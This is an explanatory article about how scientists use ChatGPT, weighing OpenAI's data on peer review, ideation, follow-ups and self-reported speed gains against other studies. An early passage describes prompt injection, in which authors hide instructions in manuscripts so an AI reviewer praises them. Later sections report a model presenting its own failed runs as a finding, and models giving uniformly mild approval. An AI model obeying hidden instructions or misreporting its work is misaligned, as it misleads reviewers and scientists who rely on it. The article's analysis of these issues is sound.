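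Funders have the same concerns about grant applications. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyze applications or write critiques. Journals' rules vary. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that, since 2023, computer science societies have added guidelines for reviewers or penalties for prompt injection, in which authors hide instructions in a manuscript so that an AI reviewer will praise it. The trick only works if a reviewer gives the manuscript to an AI, so societies that penalize it evidently expect some reviewers to do that.

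Margolis cites a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which more than half of academics said they had used AI tools while reviewing manuscripts, often against the journal's guidance. The survey relies on self-reports, but it is better evidence of how many scientists use AI for peer review than OpenAI's count, because Frontiers asked about peer review directly.

Scientists might ask ChatGPT to evaluate a manuscript for reasons other than refereeing it for a journal, most obviously because it is their own. Before submitting a paper, they might ask ChatGPT to find its weakest argument or predict the referees' objections, and no confidentiality rule prevents this if the co-authors agree. The AI Scientist and ScientistTwo have a similar step built in. A professor might want a second opinion on a student's draft, and a doctoral student who has never refereed a paper might ask whether a new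 preprint's conclusions follow from its data. A scientist reviewing a confidential submission for a journal could send ChatGPT almost the same message as any of these.

Even scientists who are refereeing may be following the journal's rules, since some journals allow limited uses such as correcting the English in a report the referee wrote alone. So the number who let ChatGPT judge a paper for a journal could be anywhere from a handful to most of the 455. OpenAI could narrow the range without reading anyone's messages, by having the classifier record whether a manuscript appears to be the scientist's own, a colleague's, a public preprint or a confidential submission. Some messages would not contain enough information to tell.

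## Who supplies the research ideas, the scientist or ChatGPT?

In most of their messages about research ideas, scientists bring ChatGPT a question or idea of their own. In about a quarter, they ask it to propose something to study. Liao and colleagues count both as ideation.

Of the scientists, 68%, or about 1,240 people, used ChatGPT for ideation. Being counted took only three such messages, which could all come from a single conversation. Someone who talked through one idea in late August therefore counts the same as someone who plans every experiment with ChatGPT. The figure also doesn't show how many scientists wanted new ideas. Liao and colleagues write on their summary page that 68% used ChatGPT "to develop research ideas", which includes anyone who only wanted criticism of an existing plan.

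智东西 reported how the ideation messages divide by what the scientist asked for. The examples in the table are messages from an imaginary plant biologist who has noticed that the tomato plants nearest the greenhouse fan have thicker stems and fewer aphids than the others.

| What the scientist asks for | Share of ideation messages | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a specific question that the scientist supplies | 35% | Can shaking alone make a plant less attractive to aphids? |
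| Refinement of an idea that the scientist already has | 36% | I plan to brush half the plants by hand every day. How can I improve this test? |
| A proposal for what to study | 23% | What could explain the plants near the fan, and which cause should I look into? |
| None of these | 6% | Go back to your earlier list |

### Exploring a direction, developing a question

The biologist starts by exploring. She asks ChatGPT what could explain the plants near the fan and gets four possible causes: moving air blows the insects off, the leaves are cooler, the air is drier, or constant shaking sets off the plant's chemical defenses. She picks the shaking because it might also explain the thick stems.

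From then on she is developing the question of whether shaking alone can deter aphids. She plans to brush half of her plants by hand every day. ChatGPT points out that brushing would also knock aphids off the leaves, so she decides to release the insects only after the brushing has ended.

Liao and colleagues found the same contrast across their sample. Scientists often ask for proposals during exploration, but typically bring their own question or idea to the second stage. The 23% in the table covers both stages, so proposals must make up more than 23% of requests during exploration and less than that later.

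These shares are a poor guide to how much ChatGPT contributes. If the biologist sends one message asking for possible causes and nine about her experiment, only a tenth of her ideation messages ask for a proposal, even though ChatGPT supplied the hypothesis that her laboratory may spend a year testing. Or she may have already suspected the shaking and asked only to check whether she had missed something. The labels record what a scientist requested, but not what she already had in mind or which suggestion she took up.

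A poor answer can also be useful. The chemist Ma Dongxin of Tsinghua University told the newspaper 光明日报 (2026), in *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？*, that when an AI misses the point, she has to state her question more clearly, which helps her sort out her own thinking. A scientist who uses ChatGPT this way benefits without adopting any of its ideas. This may be one reason respondents to OpenAI's survey estimated that ideation would take them twice as long without AI.

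### Do scientists end up with the same ideas?

Elisabeth Bik, the scientific integrity consultant who was uneasy about AI in peer review, is also concerned, 许 reports, that AI could concentrate research on the same popular topics instead of leading scientists to new ones. This could happen because scientists around the world put similar questions to a handful of models that were trained on much of the same literature. If the models give similar suggestions and scientists act on them, many laboratories will pursue the same ideas.

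The division of messages suggests some limit to how much ChatGPT could make research more uniform. The risk is greatest for the 23% of messages that ask for a proposal, because scientists who bring their own questions start from different places. But refining those scientists' plans could also make research more uniform, if ChatGPT's advice tends to turn unusual plans into standard ones.

The largest study of AI and the range of topics scientists research is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. Its senior author is the University of Chicago sociologist James Evans. The team analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods.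 They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, the papers that used AI, and checked its choices against experts' labels. It found 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

To measure how much ground a group of papers covers, Hao and colleagues used another model to convert each paper into 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map where papers on similar topics sit close together. They drew batches of papers from each field and measured how widely each batch spread across the map. The typical batch of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than the typical batch of other papers. The gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of the 200-odd subfields. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper.

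According to the abstract, AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics by 4.63%. This means that AI papers are less varied than other papers, not that science as a whole lost that share of its topics. Fewer than one paper in 100 is an AI paper. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. They found that AI spread most where data were plentiful, and scientists may have crowded into those areas even without AI.

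The study's main limit for Bik's concern is that most of the AI it covers predates chatbots. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and convolutional neural networks, which are often used to recognize images. These tools need data, so they suit topics with large datasets. ChatGPT can suggest a hypothesis about a subject with hardly any data, so its influence could be quite different. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in papers since 2023, but they call that analysis preliminary. They also miss any AI use that the title and abstract don't mention, so if the biologist tests ChatGPT's hypothesis with ordinary greenhouse methods, her paper will count as non-AI research.

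The study suggests why research could keep narrowing even if nobody wanted it to. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. An individual scientist has little reason to give up that advantage to keep the field varied.

Grant applications offer a closer test, because they describe research not yet done and the evidence concerns generative AI. *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a *PNAS* study of US applications. Applicants who used generative AI to help write their proposals tended to choose topics closer to recently funded projects. At the National Institutes of Health, proposals written with heavy use of AI won funding more often, and the papers that followed were modestly more routine.

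This is the best support for Bik's view, but it doesn't prove that AI changed anyone's topic. Applicants who were already cautious may be more likely to use a chatbot. A chatbot's standard phrasing could also make a proposal look closer to earlier ones than its topic is.

Scientists can converge on the same ideas without a chatbot's advice. Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, describes an October preprint on computer science by Evans and four colleagues, who suggest that major AI breakthroughs can draw so many researchers to the winning approach that the variety of ideas shrinks. Those researchers were following a success they had heard about, as scientists have always done. Testing Bik's claim properly would require separating the influence of ChatGPT's suggestions from fashions like this, which is hard to do with published papers alone.

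### What do scientists think of AI's suggestions?

Evans is also the senior author of a study that asked scientists to judge AI's ideas about their own research. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used a model to extract the puzzle each preprint addressed, some background, and the authors' hypotheses. They then gave 26 language models only the puzzle and background and asked them to propose hypotheses.

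The preprints' authors each received five clearly different proposals. They rated each proposal's novelty, feasibility, and probability of being true, and how much they would favor adopting it. 6,749 scientists took part, about one for every 18 preprints. They resembled the non-respondents in every characteristic Bao and colleagues could observe, but scientists with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to reply.

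The ratings were middling in every field and lowest in social science. How much AI's ideas vary depends on the model. Chat models that don't reason before answering gave very similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models gave more varied ones, which also differed from the scientists' own. Bao and colleagues couldn't firmly conclude whether humans or reasoning models cover a wider range, so their title goes too far in saying that AI lacks the imagination to diverge.

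The title's claim about negation is better supported. Every model was less likely than the human authors to propose a null hypothesis, which states that an effect or connection does not exist. In the greenhouse example, a null hypothesis would be that shaking makes no difference to aphids. Such a hypothesis can keep a laboratory from following a false lead. Bao and colleagues think the models rarely propose one because scientists seldom publish null results, which leaves few examples to train on.

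Bao and colleagues also looked for this effect in 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share of abstracts with no null findings had been falling. Afterwards it rose in both fields, and more sharply in medicine. The range of topics in medicine first widened and then narrowed. The timing is consistent with chatbots being the cause, but medical research was also returning to normal after the COVID-19 pandemic, and it is hard to separate the two explanations by comparing the years before and after 2022.

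Scientists were more willing to adopt AI ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. They also gave more than twice as much weight to an idea's probability of being true as to its novelty. So if ChatGPT offered our biologist ten very different directions, she might well choose the one closest to her existing work. That would slow the search for new topics, but it would also work against the uniformity that Bik fears, because scientists with different backgrounds would pick different suggestions from the same list.

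ChatGPT may do better in everyday use than the models did in this test. The judges had already chosen their own hypotheses and may have been reluctant to prefer someone else's. The models worked from a short description of the problem, whereas a scientist using ChatGPT can reject a dull suggestion, explain why and ask again. The models tested were also older than those the scientists in OpenAI's program used, because Bao and colleagues published their study in June 2026, before the program opened.

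### Good ideas and poor judges

Some individual cases are more impressive than the average ratings. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张佳欣, 2026) describes two that involved Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, a system in which several AI agents work on a problem together. In 2025, researchers at Imperial College London used it to study how bacteria exchange DNA across species. They gave it only published literature and data, and after about two days it produced an explanation that largely matched what they had concluded from years of unpublished experiments.

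In the other case, the company Dewpoint Therapeutics was looking for ways to dissolve certain clusters of molecules in cells. Co-Scientist suggested gluing the clusters together instead, which might stop the cell from reading a stretch of DNA called MYC. The laboratory had never considered this. The researchers found the idea appealing, but it is still far from being a treatment. The two cases show that AI can suggest something unexpected, but not how often it does, because people tend to report successes and forget failures.

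The research ideas that AI produces routinely look weaker. The economist Zhu Chen of China Agricultural University built a system of AI agents that generates research questions from a local database. In 14 runs it produced 79 questions, and 87% of them met three basic conditions: the data included the necessary variables, the research design suited the data, and the statistical method was feasible. Zhu told Guangming Daily that these questions were acceptable in form. Another researcher read nearly all of the more than 200 AI-generated papers that a University of Zurich team had made public. Very few of the topics seemed worth pursuing to this researcher, who put most at the level of a new graduate student.

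If AI can produce many workable questions, the hard part becomes choosing among them. Scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. ChatGPT would be more helpful if it could also pick the best hypotheses, but models have so far been bad at this.

Bao and colleagues tested whether three leading AI models, which other developers had trained to predict human preferences, could tell which of two AI-generated hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. Guessing would be right half the time. The best model picked the hypothesis the scientist had found more novel 49% of the time, and the one the scientist had found more probable 55% of the time. Human experts often disagree with each other too. In a separate set of conference submissions, reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time.

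General-purpose models did no better when Bao and colleagues had three of them rate hypotheses that scientists had already rated. None of the models' ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The models also scored most ideas slightly above the middle of the rating scale, so a scientist who asks one to rate an idea will probably get mild approval whatever the idea is.

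Training can reduce the problem. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings, and 69% of the time it correctly identified which of two biology hypotheses a scientist had found more novel. But a model trained on scientists' ratings may also learn their preference for familiar ideas.

Poor judgment of this kind matters because scientists in OpenAI's program often ask ChatGPT to evaluate their ideas. When ChatGPT finds a specific flaw, such as that brushing would knock aphids off the leaves, the biologist can see for herself that it is right. But she has no quick way to check a claim that the shaking hypothesis is more promising than the one about cooler leaves. Unless newer models are much better at judging ideas than the ones Bao and colleagues tested, she has little reason to trust such a claim.

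### From a chat to a published paper

OpenAI's study ends too early to show what became of the ideas. 许 reports that Chris Liao, a co-author of the study, considers AI's effect on ideation an important open question, even though AI has already helped scientists work faster. Liao wants to know how many AI-generated ideas end up in final papers and what wider effects they have. Some respondents to OpenAI's survey expect AI to lead them to better questions, but the messages can't show whether it has, because they end on September 22 and an idea from August may take years to become a paper, if it ever does.

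Counting the AI-generated ideas would be difficult even with the papers in hand. The biologist noticed the odd plants, ChatGPT suggested shaking as the cause, and she chose it from four possibilities and designed the experiment. She will probably present the hypothesis as her own when she publishes, and by then she may not remember where it came from.

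## How often do scientists question ChatGPT's output?

After about a third of their requests, scientists ask ChatGPT to explain, check or change what it just produced. Liao and colleagues counted these follow-ups because scientists may have to spend time checking and improving AI output even when the AI does the research task. They take the count as a sign that scientists stay involved in the work they give to ChatGPT.

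### What counts as a follow-up

EconoTimes explains that a request counts as followed up if the scientist's next scientific message in the same conversation comes within seven days and asks for clarification, checking or revision. The follow-up rate is the share of requests that are followed up. In the invented example below, the plant biologist has finished her brushing experiment and is working on the results, and all her messages are in one conversation.

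| Day | The biologist's message | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Plot the aphid counts for the brushed and unbrushed plants | Request, followed up |
| Monday | The error bars look too small. Check how you calculated them | Follow-up to the plot |
| Tuesday | Which statistical test suits 24 plants? | Request, not followed up |
| Tuesday | Suggest a retirement present for a colleague | Ignored, because it isn't science |
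| Tuesday | Write a methods paragraph that describes the test | Request, not followed up in time |
| Friday of the next week | Cut that paragraph by half | Ten days later, so too late to count |

The biologist followed up on one of three requests, or 33%. The average scientist's rate was 31.8%. (The example doesn't treat follow-ups as new requests, because 智东西 describes the rate as a share of initial requests.)

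The measure misses some real checks. If the biologist pasted her plot into a new conversation to get a fresh opinion, that wouldn't count, though it may be a better test than asking again in the old one. The measure also counts messages that express no doubt, since someone who asks what an error bar shows may just want to learn.

### Writing gets the most follow-ups

Writing and communication has the highest follow-up rate, at 38%, according to 智东西. Research software and the analysis of evidence and theory are both at 34%. All three are above the overall average, so some other activities must be below it. Reading is probably one of them, because it is the largest activity.

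Scientists may follow up more on writing than on paper summaries because many follow-ups on writing are about taste, and because scientists who doubt a summary may open the paper instead of asking ChatGPT about it. If follow-ups mainly reflected a fear of mistakes, summaries would probably get more of them, since a wrong summary can send a project in the wrong direction and so do more harm than a clumsy sentence.

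When Codex writes software, it can run the program and correct some errors before the scientist sees it. If the program still crashes, the scientist may fix a line by hand. The most dangerous errors are in programs that run smoothly and produce a plausible wrong number, because scientists won't follow up on those errors unless they go looking for them.

### Requests that need more expertise

Liao and colleagues also found that, within the same scientific task, scientists follow up more often on requests that require more scientific expertise. The classifier judged the expertise each request required, not the sender's seniority.

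Requests within the same task can need very different amounts of scientific expertise. In writing, for example, correcting a paragraph's grammar needs hardly any, but explaining why the aphid results contradict an earlier study needs a good deal. Comparing requests within a task is sensible because follow-up rates differ between tasks. If the comparison mixed tasks, a higher rate for requests that need more expertise might only mean that more of them were about software, for instance.

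The result is OpenAI's best evidence that scientists pay more attention when the work is harder, but it has other possible explanations. ChatGPT may do worse on harder requests, so the same amount of care would turn up more errors. Its answers may also be harder to understand, leading to more requests for clarification. The result may also reflect who is asking, since an experienced scientist is likely to send more expert requests than a new student and is more likely to notice a wrong answer.

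### Do scientists "stay involved"?

OpenAI's summary page presents the finding under the heading "Scientists stay involved even after delegating tasks to ChatGPT". That is fair for the third of requests with a follow-up, since anyone who asks for a change has presumably looked at the answer and formed an opinion of it. But a reader could easily take the heading to mean that scientists check ChatGPT's output, and the follow-up rate can't show whether they do.

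The 31.8% follow-up rate combines requests made for different reasons. A biologist who immediately asks ChatGPT for another version of a methods paragraph may have checked it against her notebook and found an error, seen that it was poor without checking, or found nothing wrong but wanted something shorter. A classifier could separate some of these cases, because people often say what they want changed. A separate rate for requests to check would be better evidence of care than the combined rate.

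The requests without a follow-up are harder to interpret. If the biologist moves on to something else, she may have checked the paragraph and found it good, thought it looked good without checking it, or pasted it into her manuscript unread. The conversation would look the same in each case, so even someone who read all of it couldn't tell which had happened.

Without a comparison group, it is also hard to tell whether 31.8% is high. If lawyers follow up just as often, the figure reflects how people use chatbots in general and has little to do with science. A change over time would be ambiguous too, because the rate would fall if the models made fewer mistakes or if scientists stopped looking for them.

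### How researchers check

Much of the checking probably happens outside the chat. For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), Gautam, Choi and colleagues asked 15 researchers to think aloud in 60- to 90-minute sessions while they used AI to find papers, summarize them and develop research questions. Participants used an AI tool of their choice, then Research Rabbit, which finds related papers through citations, and Elicit, which uses a language model to summarize papers and answer questions about them.

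All 15 relied on signs of a paper's credibility, such as whether they knew the author, where the paper had appeared and how often others had cited it. Eight checked names, publication years and citations by hand, often more than once. One of the eight read the abstract first to make sure the AI hadn't made something up or taken it out of context. OpenAI's message data would not show any of these checks.

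Some careful habits would lower a scientist's follow-up rate. Ten participants used AI only for low-stakes tasks, where there is less to check. Others wrote long, detailed instructions so that the first answer would be more specific. One participant had given up on AI tools after too many confident but poorly grounded answers. In OpenAI's data, a scientist who abandons a conversation in frustration looks the same as one who got what they wanted.

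The think-aloud sessions also show why errors are hard to spot. Seven participants noticed that the tools' answers sounded equally confident whether or not a question had a clear answer, so the tone didn't indicate which statements needed checking. One had told ChatGPT that a citation didn't exist, and got an apology and more citations that seemed meant to impress. The same participant had also received citations that were probably real but unrelated to the subject, a problem that checking only whether a paper exists would not reveal.

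Beginners have the most trouble judging ChatGPT's output. An associate professor in the study said that students would never know whether the information applied to their problem. If so, a low follow-up rate among students could be more worrying than a high rate among their supervisors.

The study is small, and 11 of the 15 participants were doctoral students. They worked on set tasks while others watched, and one of the tasks was to evaluate AI-generated summaries, so they probably checked more than they would have alone. Gautam and colleagues write that participants consistently verified each AI output, but by their own count only eight did so by hand. Still, the study is a better guide to how researchers check than message counts, because it records what people did between messages.

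*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026 by the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, reports similar findings from interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Several interviewees said they compare AI answers with the original publications. They also worried about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favored hypothesis. Every study in such an answer may be real and correctly summarized, so comparing the answer with its sources won't reveal the problem. The scientist has to search for relevant studies that the tool left out.

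Scientists who use agents have more to check. Ai2 points out that researchers may also need to know whether an agent followed the method they asked for and what information it used. They can't learn either from the finished result alone.

### How much of the output needs correcting?

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own everyday work, including data analysis, planning research projects and graphic design. It grades their output against the same requirements it would apply to an employee's, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it.

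One of the mistakes would have been easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader would have had to examine the setup to discover that this finding was false. Because the model didn't recognize its own mistake, scientists also have reason not to rely on asking ChatGPT to check itself, although such a request counts as a follow-up.

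Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Most scientists ask ChatGPT for smaller pieces of work than Epoch's tasks, so it would be wrong to conclude that a third of what they get is faulty. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Epoch removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try. However, many of the scientists in the study were probably using weaker models than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, because the program started with the older GPT-5.6 family.

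### The time that checking takes

In OpenAI's survey, 45.4% of respondents, or about 114 people, said the time needed to check and correct output was a difficulty in using ChatGPT. 智东西 reported that this was the most common difficulty. Scientists in Google's survey also expressed "substantial demand for output verification", according to Codreanu and colleagues.

The 45.4% figure is stronger evidence of checking than the follow-up rate, because people who accept every answer spend no time checking. But the other 55% may well check too. Some may check quickly, or see checking as a normal part of research rather than a difficulty. Others may check so little that it takes hardly any time, and their lack of complaint would then reflect inadequate checking.

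许 writes that the time spent on checking limits ChatGPT's value. How much depends on how long the checking takes, which a count of people who find it a difficulty doesn't measure. It also matters whether respondents included checking time when they estimated how much faster they work with AI.

EconoTimes reported that 25.5% of survey respondents picked difficulty validating or reproducing results as a main constraint on their research in general. Laboratories had this problem long before ChatGPT, so the figure is only weak evidence about the quality of its answers.

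智东西 connects the survey to the message data by saying that the follow-ups took up scientists' time. They did, but a follow-up can take seconds to type, while reading a paper to verify a summary of it can take an hour, so the complaint about checking may be mostly about work that the messages don't record. OpenAI could test this by comparing how often respondents followed up, depending on whether they named checking as a difficulty, if they agreed to have their answers linked to their message labels. If the two groups followed up equally often, the lost time was probably spent outside the chat.

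## Does ChatGPT make these scientists almost twice as fast?

The scientists think so, but nobody timed them. In OpenAI's survey, they estimated that they would need 1.9 times as long to do the same amount of work at the same quality without AI. As EconoTimes pointed out, OpenAI did not compare them with a separate group working without the tools.

The 1.9 is an average over eight scientific activities. 智东西 reported that the estimates ranged from 1.35 for research administration to 2.83 for research software. 许 gave a figure of about two for ideation. A ratio of 1.9 means that work takes 1/1.9, or 53%, as long with AI as without it, which is a saving of 47%.

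| | Time ratio | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Research software | 2.83 | 65% |
| Ideation | about 2 | about 50% |
| Average of eight activities | 1.9 | 47% |
| Research administration | 1.35 | 26% |

Software raises the average. If OpenAI weighted all eight activities equally, the other seven average about 1.8. Administration may come last because much of it is waiting for other people to answer or approve something, which ChatGPT can't speed up.

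### Imagining the same work without AI

An honest answer to OpenAI's question can overstate how much time a scientist saved. Suppose the plant biologist has to count the aphids in 600 photographs. With Codex, she needs one day to write and test a program that counts them. Writing the same program alone would take her three days, so her honest answer is a ratio of 3. But without AI she would have counted the aphids by eye in a day and a half instead of writing a program. Codex therefore saved her half a day, and the ratio that matters to her is 1.5.

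People with a new tool often do different work, and asking how long the *same* work would have taken without it then overstates the time they saved. It can also miss later benefits, such as the biologist being able to use the program again if she has thousands more photographs next year.

The question may have no sensible answer for ideation. The biologist might have thought of the shaking hypothesis herself in an afternoon, or never. The respondents' estimates come to about a twofold speedup for ideation, but it is hard to say what they were estimating.

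Agents add another ambiguity. Say the biologist spends ten minutes writing instructions, Codex works alone for an hour, and the same job would have taken her three hours by hand. The ratio is 18 if she counts only her own minutes, and about 2.6 if she counts from start to finish. Two respondents with identical experiences could therefore give different answers.

The scientists also had to judge whether the quality was the same. A scientist who missed an error like the one GPT-6 Astra made in Epoch AI's pilot experiment would report saving a lot of time on work of equal quality.

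### From eight activities to a working week

Even if every estimate were exactly right, the average of the ratios would not show how much faster a scientist gets through a week. Take software and administration alone, in equal amounts. The joint ratio depends on whether the amounts are equal with AI or without it:

| | Software | Administration | Both | Joint ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours of each *with* AI | 28.3 hours without AI | 13.5 hours without AI | 20 hours with AI, 41.8 without | 2.09 |
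| Ten hours of each *without* AI | 3.5 hours with AI | 7.4 hours with AI | 10.9 hours with AI, 20 without | 1.83 |

The result is lower in the second case because AI shortens the software work so much that administration takes up two-thirds of the remaining time.

The simple average of 2.83 and 1.35 is also 2.09, so averaging the ratios amounts to assuming that scientists who use AI spend equal time on each activity, which few do. A computational physicist who writes code all day would gain more than the average, and a head of department would gain less.

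EconoTimes says the 1.9 is an average across eight workflows, which suggests that OpenAI weighted them equally, but neither EconoTimes nor 智东西 says so outright. OpenAI may have the data for a better calculation. According to its caption, a chart that 智东西 reproduced shows the estimated gain for each activity and a share of time for AI use. If OpenAI also knows how many hours respondents spend on each activity, it could calculate a ratio for their actual weeks.

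The share of time also matters because a ratio of 2.83 could describe all of a scientist's programming or only the part done with AI. If it describes all of it, and the scientist uses AI for half of those hours, then the AI-assisted half must have gone 4.7 times as fast, since the other half takes as long as it would have without AI. That is a much stronger claim than a 2.83-fold speedup on the AI-assisted part alone.

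If the ratios describe only work done with AI, the whole week speeds up by less than a factor of 1.9. A scientist who works 40 hours a week, ten of them with AI at a ratio of 1.9, would need 49 hours to do the same work without it, so the week goes about 1.2 times as fast. The nine hours saved are not far from the nearly seven a week that scientists reported to Codreanu and colleagues at Google. EconoTimes' headline that AI nearly halves "research time" would be wrong for this scientist, even with a correct ratio of 1.9.

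A few very high estimates can also distort the average. Suppose nine out of ten respondents put their ratio at 1.5 and the tenth puts it at 5.5. The average ratio is 1.9, but nine of the ten save only a third of their time, and the average saving across all ten is 38%, not 47%. The average saving falls short in this way whenever people's ratios differ, because a very high ratio can raise the average ratio without limit, while nobody can save more than 100% of their time. So if the 1.9 is an ordinary average, 47% is the most that respondents could have saved on average, and the true figure is probably lower. The median estimate would better describe the typical respondent, because a few extreme answers would hardly affect it.

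### Does the 1.9 include checking?

Time spent on checking reduces the saving, as البيان noted, but the coverage doesn't make clear whether respondents had already subtracted it. The condition of equal quality suggests that they should have, since reaching that quality includes correcting mistakes. But the question as reported doesn't mention checking, and respondents could easily remember how quickly ChatGPT drafted a paragraph and forget a half hour spent checking its references.

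Forgetting to count extra checking would make a big difference. At a ratio of 2.83, an hour of software work with AI replaces two hours and 50 minutes without it. If the scientist didn't count half an hour of extra checking, the true ratio is about 1.9. For administration, an hour with AI replaces 81 minutes without it, so 21 uncounted minutes would cancel the gain.

Respondents are even less likely to have counted errors that are found late. A colleague may discover a bug in an analysis only when trying to reproduce the result months later. OpenAI ran its survey during the summer pilot, too early for anyone to know how much time the summer's mistakes would take to fix.

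### Are people good judges of their own speed?

Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the reported gains for a more basic reason. Glynn thinks, Xu reports, that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it than others. Many of OpenAI's respondents are presumably enthusiasts, since they sought out the tools.

A trial with programmers supports Glynn's first claim. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Experienced developers worked on a series of tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

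In OpenAI's terms, the developers reported a time ratio of 1.25 when the true one was 0.84. They could also judge this better than OpenAI's respondents, because they had just done tasks both with and without AI. A scientist who has used ChatGPT every day for two years has to guess what the work would be like without it.

Outside experts were no more accurate, with specialists in economics predicting that AI would shorten the tasks by 39% and specialists in machine learning predicting 38%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown, such as the size and quality standards of the projects and the developers' experience with AI tools. They can't completely rule out that the experiment's design contributed, but they think it is unlikely to be the main explanation because the slowdown held up across their analyses.

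METR's trial doesn't show that AI slows scientists down in 2026. The developers used the AI tools of February to June 2025, while the scientists in OpenAI's program had much stronger models and agents that can carry out a long task alone. The developers' misjudgment is less dated, because it concerns people's sense of time more than the quality of the tools. It may matter less as the real gains grow, though, since someone who finishes a week's work in an afternoon may misjudge the size of the gain but is unlikely to mistake it for a loss.

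The developers in METR's study overestimated their ratio by a factor of about 1.5. If OpenAI's respondents did the same, their true average would be 1.3 instead of 1.9, and the saving would fall by more than half, from 47% to 22%. The ratio for software would drop to 1.9 and the ratio for administration to 0.9, which means that AI would slow administration down slightly. This is only an illustration, because scientists with newer tools may misjudge by more, by less or not at all.

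An earlier trial at Google had the opposite result. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) timed 96 of the company's software engineers on a complex programming task. Three AI features shortened the task by about 21%, although the margin of error was large. METR's developers wrongly believed they had made a saving of almost exactly that size. A programmer who says that AI saves a fifth of their time could therefore be right or badly wrong.

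Paradis and colleagues warn that their estimate, from a lab study with Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024, may not apply to other tools or later years. They also found that engineers who spent more hours a day on code-related work were faster with AI. If that holds for scientists, a biologist who programs once a month would gain less from AI than a computational physicist. But the pattern could reverse with today's agents, which can write a whole program for someone who barely knows how to program.

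Both trials studied professional programmers, so they are most relevant to the 2.83 estimate for research software and much less relevant to reading a paper or planning an experiment. For those activities, the reason to doubt the estimates is that people are generally poor at imagining how long something would have taken.

Glynn's second claim, about enthusiasts, is plausible but harder to support. People who applied for a tool have some reason to feel that it was worth having. However, neither trial's headline results compare enthusiasts with skeptics. The closest evidence is from METR's panel of experts, where the machine learning specialists, who may be keener on AI, made predictions no less accurate than the economists' predictions. But they were predicting other people's speed, and Glynn was talking about people who judge their own.

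A larger survey would not settle any of this, because if most respondents overestimate their speed, the average will be too high no matter how many people answer.

### How much can the estimates support?

The estimates are good evidence that scientists in the program *feel* faster with AI, on average, in every activity, since even the estimate for administration was above one. The wide gap between software and administration is probably at least partly real, because the benefits of AI also varied widely between knowledge-work tasks in earlier studies that Liao and colleagues cite. But people in the METR trial badly misjudged their speed when programming, so the ratio for software may be inflated more than the rest.

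The estimates don't show that these scientists get nearly twice as much research done. A laboratory head who read the 1.9 that way might promise a funder to finish a two-year project in one. But the ratio describes tasks, and a project also depends on things AI doesn't speed up, such as growing plants and waiting for referees. Finishing a task faster also doesn't always lead to more research, because a scientist can spend the saved hours teaching or go home earlier.

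### The experiment that would replace the estimate

OpenAI could measure the time ratio by adapting METR's method. At the start of each week, a scientist would list the coming tasks, say what would count as finishing each one, and estimate how long it would take without AI. A random draw would then decide which tasks could involve AI. The order matters because scientists who can choose what to submit may hold back the tasks they would hate to do without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial will understate its benefit.

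For each task, the scientists would record both the minutes they spent working, including checking, and the time from start to finish. This would settle the ambiguity about agents that work alone. Specialists who didn't know which tasks had involved AI would grade the results. After a few months, the scientists would report any mistakes they had found since, and OpenAI would add the time spent fixing them.

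At the end, participants would estimate their own time ratio, as in the survey. Comparing this estimate with the measured ratio would show how well scientists judge their speed, without assuming that their error matches that of programmers. If participants also described their attitude to AI before the trial, OpenAI could check whether enthusiasts misjudge their speed more.

Such a trial needn't be huge. Suppose two-thirds of tasks take between half and twice as long as the scientist predicted. By a standard calculation, about 40 tasks, half of them done with AI, would usually be enough to detect a true ratio of 1.9. Detecting a ratio of 1.3, which is closer to no effect, would take about 220 tasks. Detecting that ratio separately in each of the eight activities would take about 1,760 tasks, or about seven from each of the 251 people who answered the survey.

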